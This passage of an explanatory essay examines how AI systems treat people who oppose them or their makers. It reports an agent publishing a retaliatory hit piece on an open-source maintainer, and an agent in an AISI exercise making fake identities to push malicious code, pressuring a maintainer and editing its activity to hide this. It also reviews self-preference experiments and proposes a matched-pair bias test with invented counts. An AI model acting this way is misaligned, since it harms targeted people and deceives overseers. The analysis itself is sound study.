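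The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh's own account, quotes the post at length. The agent wrote that he had felt threatened, had "lashed out" and was protecting "his little fiefdom". It had searched his record and found that the project had accepted a 25% speed improvement from him, while he had rejected its own 36% improvement, which it called hypocrisy. Shambaugh says the post also presented made-up details as true and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet.

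The comparison between the two improvements leaves out the reason for the decision. In a later post, Shambaugh explains that he had found the possible improvement himself and set it aside as an easy first task for new programmers. Writing it up took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile to be worth having, whoever wrote the code. So even if both percentages were right, the accusation was unfair.

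The agent's log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists the rejection under "Obstacle encountered" and the blog post under "Counterattack". Its lessons include "Research is weaponizable", and its next steps include watching whether Shambaugh "doubles down". This looks like an agent removing an obstacle to its goal, though a model imitating an angry blogger might use the same words. A model's description of its own motives is also weak evidence, as with the Google chatbot's "admission" to Starbuck.

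Shambaugh collected better evidence from the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The Shamblog reports that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This suggests nobody was typing each step, but a person could still have sent one instruction to retaliate.

The operator later came forward anonymously. On The Shamblog, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says they mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words. After the agent reported complaints about its post, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file included the description "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to back down when the agent was right, but also the line "Don't be an asshole". It contained no mention of Shambaugh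 or revenge.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was only pretending to be an agent. These estimates are one person's judgment, based partly on the word of an anonymous operator who had a reason to play down their role. If the agent did act without direction, its combative personality and the blocked task probably both contributed, but we can't tell from this case how much each mattered.

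About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. Ars Technica then published an article about the attack with made-up quotations from Shambaugh. It admitted that AI had produced them and retracted the article. Shambaugh also worries that a future employer will ask an assistant about him and the assistant will repeat the attack. An assistant that checked who wrote the post, and why, would have good reason to disregard it.

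### A second maintainer under pressure

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a clearer case of an agent acting against someone in its way during a cybersecurity exercise that gave agents access to the real internet. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, which took place without the cyber safeguards Anthropic applies to models on general release.

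In the worst run, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented online identities and used them to press one maintainer for approval. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent told a maintainer "I don't think your warning is fair". Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that, when challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under another identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

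In this case, investigators could examine the run itself instead of relying on an anonymous operator. The pressure also served the task directly, because the agent needed approval for the code. But the nine runs out of 43 included other kinds of unsanctioned action, so they don't show how often Mythos 5 pressures people. The agent also doesn't seem to have published accusations against the maintainer. The case is evidence that an agent may treat a person as an obstacle, which is only one of the steps that led to the attack on Shambaugh.

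### Do models favour the companies that made them?

Controlled experiments can separate a model's preferences from the circumstances of a particular quarrel. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries to eight models. In the basic task, a model was given two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, and had to write one of the names next to each word. A model with no preference would favour its own name about 50% of the time.

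On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87% to 98% of choices. The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through the developer API, where no system prompt identified it as ChatGPT and the model seemed unable to identify itself.

This let the researchers assign identities, using 240 queries for each condition. The table shows how often each model's choice favoured its real maker's side. For GPT-4o the rival is Gemini, and for Gemini it is ChatGPT.

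| Model and choice | Told its real identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-4o: Sam Altman over Sundar Pichai | 38% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Altman | 96% | 95% |

The preference mostly followed the name the model was given, even when that name was false. The effect was weaker for chief executives. GPT-4o favoured Google's Pichai over OpenAI's Altman even under its real name, ChatGPT, though by less than under the name Gemini. What models had learned about the two men apparently affected the preference more than the men's employers did.

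Because pairing a company's name with a word like "wonderful" is harmless, Lehr and colleagues also tested more realistic decisions. In the test closest to the treatment of critics, GPT-4o rated a fictional candidate for a marketing job who praised one model and dismissed another. When told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave the candidate who praised GPT an average of 5.17 on a seven-point scale and the candidate who praised Gemini 4.98. When told that it was Gemini, it rated the candidate who praised Gemini higher, at 5.12 compared with 5.05.

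Lehr and colleagues also express these gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by how much individual scores vary. For the first pair, d is 0.76, which is fairly large, mainly because the model gave almost the same score every time. The gap itself is under a fifth of a point. A recruiter reading one assessment would hardly notice it, but a company that ranked hundreds of similar applicants by score could turn people down because of it.

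Across the job, software and medical-chatbot scenarios, the scores favoured the option linked to the model's assigned identity 65.6% of the time. When half the variants were repeated with an added instruction to be neutral and unbiased, the figure was 64.9%. Telling an assistant to be fair to critics may therefore do very little.

The job experiment can't show whether criticism itself lowers the score, because each candidate praised one model and dismissed the other in the same profile. A third candidate who mentioned neither model would have helped. The candidates were also fictional, and the models date from 2025. Lehr and colleagues didn't test whether an assistant makes false statements about a real person who has criticised its maker.

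### A matched-pair test

A researcher could test how an assistant treats a company's critics by pairing each critic with a supporter who has a similar profession, country, level of fame and amount of press coverage. For example, a professor who calls for the company's break-up might be paired with one who has publicly defended it. The researcher would then ask the assistant the same questions about both, such as who they are, what they have achieved, what others criticise them for and whether they are trustworthy.

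Graders would then count unsupported negative claims, refusals, omitted achievements and loaded words. A negative claim is unsupported if no reliable source backs it. A refusal is any failure to answer a question that public information could answer. For omitted achievements, the tester lists each person's five main achievements beforehand and checks whether a biography mentions them. Loaded words include "disgruntled" for a critic and "visionary" for a supporter. The graders should see the answers with the names and the company removed, so that their own sympathies affect the counts less.

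Suppose a tester asks Company A's assistant ten questions about each of 50 critics of the company and 50 supporters. Two of the ten ask for a biography, so the assistant has 500 chances to omit an achievement in each group. The tester puts the same questions to an assistant from Company B, which has no part in the dispute. The counts below are invented.

| Count | A's assistant: critics / supporters | B's assistant: critics / supporters | Gap for A minus gap for B |
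|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported negative claims | 30 / 18 | 27 / 17 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Refusals | 40 / 10 | 12 / 10 | 30 − 2 = 28 |
| Omitted achievements | 220 / 180 | 210 / 175 | 40 − 35 = 5 |
| Loaded words | 65 / 45 | 60 / 42 | 20 − 18 = 2 |

A's assistant makes two thirds more unsupported negative claims about critics, but B's assistant does nearly the same, so the increase may not mean that A's assistant smears them. Outspoken people may attract more hostile coverage, and both models were probably trained on it. However, A's assistant refuses 40 questions about critics and B's only 12, which suggests that something at Company A causes the difference, perhaps a filter that its lawyers requested.

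Refusals also lower the other counts. A's assistant makes unsupported negative claims in 6.5% of its answers about critics (30 of 460) and 3.7% of its answers about supporters (18 of 490). Testers should publish rates both per question asked and per question answered.

One person can distort the totals. If 12 of the 30 negative claims concern a single critic, the other 49 critics have 18, the same as the supporters. The assistant may have confused that critic with someone else, which is a serious error but not a bias against critics. With only 50 pairs, the tester should check whether the result still holds when any one pair is removed.

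Subtracting B's gap would also hide the kind of harm that Roose describes, where coverage of a quarrel makes several companies' models hostile to the same person. He would still be harmed if they were all equally hostile. The subtraction helps to find out whether Company A is at fault, but the raw gap is the measure of how critics are treated. B may also have a conflict of interest, because many people who criticise one AI company criticise them all.

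Critics are hard to match with supporters because a journalist's achievements often include the criticism itself, while a supporter may be an investor whose achievements are easy to count. Some critics will also have done things that deserve criticism. To control for this, a tester could write one fictional biography and change only whether its subject praised or criticised the company. This removes differences between people, but it can't show how the model's knowledge of real people affects its answers, so a tester would need both designs. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o's preference vanished in the developers' version, which suggests testing the public product.

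Refusals can have causes that the company didn't intend. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research his own case, they often ended the conversation, which he attributed to safety filters. Commenters on his post said instead that people had filled the agent's pages with text that makes Claude stop. An assistant that opened those pages would stop regardless of what it might have said about Shambaugh, so a tester would be wrong to count this as bias against him.

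### Equal treatment or extra safeguards

One possible norm is to treat critics the same as everybody else. An assistant would require the same standard of evidence for an accusation against its maker's fiercest opponent as for one against a stranger. Developers who promise even-handedness are in effect promising this, and a matched-pair test can check it. The norm also doesn't require the assistant to know who the critics are. If a company gave its assistant a list of critics, even to protect them, a later employee could use the list against them by changing one line.

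A company can mistakenly believe it has treated everyone equally. The neutral instruction in Lehr and colleagues' experiments barely changed the results. Equal treatment can also leave out something users need to know. If a user asks ChatGPT whether a lawsuit against OpenAI has merit, even a fair answer may not mention that OpenAI, the defendant, makes ChatGPT.

So there is a good case for disclosure. The assistant doesn't need a list of critics, because it only has to recognize when a question involves its maker. It could write, "OpenAI, which makes this assistant, is the defendant in this case, so you may want to read independent reporting as well." A sentence like this takes little time to read. It should appear when the dispute is relevant, not whenever a critic's name comes up. Suppose Jana Holt, the accountant with a convicted namesake, has publicly complained that an assistant confused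 the two women. The assistant should disclose its maker's involvement to a user who asks about that complaint. If the user asks only whether she prepares tax returns, the disclosure is unnecessary, and mentioning the complaint could make her look like a troublemaker.

But disclosure doesn't make an unfair answer fair. Rathbun said near the top of the post about Shambaugh that he had just rejected Rathbun's code, and many readers still believed the post. A company could even use a disclosure as cover for a slanted answer, much as companies use general warnings about mistakes. Using outside reporting and including the critic's best evidence would do more, because both change the answer itself.

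Safeguards can also make an assistant too deferential to critics. A company that fears looking vindictive might train its assistant to praise critics, leave out their mistakes and accept their claims about the company without checking. If the professional body had disciplined Jana Holt for losing clients' money, her complaint about an AI company would not justify hiding that from a prospective client. Such deference misleads users, just as hostility does, and would give anyone with something to hide a reason to pick a public fight with an AI company. It can also be unfair to the company's staff, who are living people too and may face false accusations from a critic. A matched-pair test can detect this error if the tester also counts unsupported praise and omitted criticism, and treats a gap in either direction as a failure.

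It therefore seems better for assistants to apply the same standards to claims about anyone, and to disclose when their maker is involved, than to show special leniency. Those standards aren't enough for agents, which can act without being asked a question. Nobody asked Rathbun about Shambaugh. When someone refuses an agent's request, the agent has no good reason to research that person's character, and it should have to get a human's approval before it publishes anything about them. Rathbun's operator had told it to respond to comments without asking.
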